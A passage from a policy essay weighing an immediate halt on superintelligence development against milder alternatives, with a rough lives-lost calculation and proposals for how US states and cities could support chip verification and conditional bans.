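### Lost benefits and milder alternatives

A halt would also delay whatever good an ASI might do. About 60 million people die each year. If an ASI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, lowering the chance of extinction from 10 to 5 percent would save 400 million lives on average, so a delay of up to about 67 years would save more lives than it lost. If an ASI would prevent half of all deaths, that limit falls to about 13 years. The assumed risks and benefits are invented,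 and the calculation ignores future generations. Counting them would greatly favour delay. A halt is worthwhile only if people use it to make ASI safer, because otherwise the delay would lose lives without reducing the danger.

Some people think no ban is necessary. They may doubt that ASI is possible soon, or expect engineers to find and fix problems as they have with other machines. The forecasts of AGI around 2050 give them some support. If those forecasts are right, a treaty signed in 2027 would forbid thousands of useful models for decades without preventing anything. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" want tools for a slowdown, which suit this uncertainty better than a ban because they have few downsides until somebody uses them.

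Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues against waiting for another warning. Scher and colleagues give two practical reasons not to wait. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and every year of waiting adds chips that inspectors would have to find. They also doubt that defences could keep pace with every new weapon an ASI might make possible. Others hope that AI systems will work out how to make ASI safe, so that a short pause would be enough. That might happen, but people would first have to trust the AI systems doing the work, and making AI trustworthy is part of the problem those systems are supposed to solve.

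The case for starting to build the means of verification now is stronger than the case for an immediate halt. It does not depend on superintelligence being close, and having those means in place would make a later ban more credible. The case for an immediate halt depends on how large the danger is, and informed people disagree widely about that.

### What cities and states could contribute

The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so California cannot sign an agreement with China. But international inspectors would have to visit particular buildings, and local governments know a good deal about those because they issue the permits, inspect the wiring and often supply the water. A state could require the owner of a large data centre to report how many AI chips it holds and to keep records that an inspector could check later. Indiana exempts data centres from sales tax and could make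 such records a condition of the exemption. That would give the state more influence over the New Carlisle site than Bloomington's ordinance could have.

State laws could also supply the incident reports that Triolo thinks the channel between Washington and Beijing will need. SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide for such reports, but California would have to widen its definition of an incident to be sure of hearing about another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

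A state that fears acting alone could pass a law that takes effect only when others join. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, which Maryland was the first to join, in 2007, states promise to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote once members control a majority of the electoral college. The members do not yet have that majority. California could pass a ban on ASI development that would begin when Texas, Washington and other states with the necessary staff and data centres had passed the same law. Developers could not then avoid the ban by moving to one of those states. But any one of these states could block the ban everywhere by refusing to join, and Congress could override them all.

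California could also make its ban depend on an international agreement. If the ban took effect only once the federal government announced that an agreement with China was in force, it would not interfere with the president's negotiations. It would add little legal force, because federal law would probably bind Californian developers by then. Its main value would come earlier, as evidence to Chinese negotiators that the state with most of America's leading developers was ready to stop development.

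Bloomington could contribute through its university, where computer scientists could study how inspectors might tell from outside whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one.
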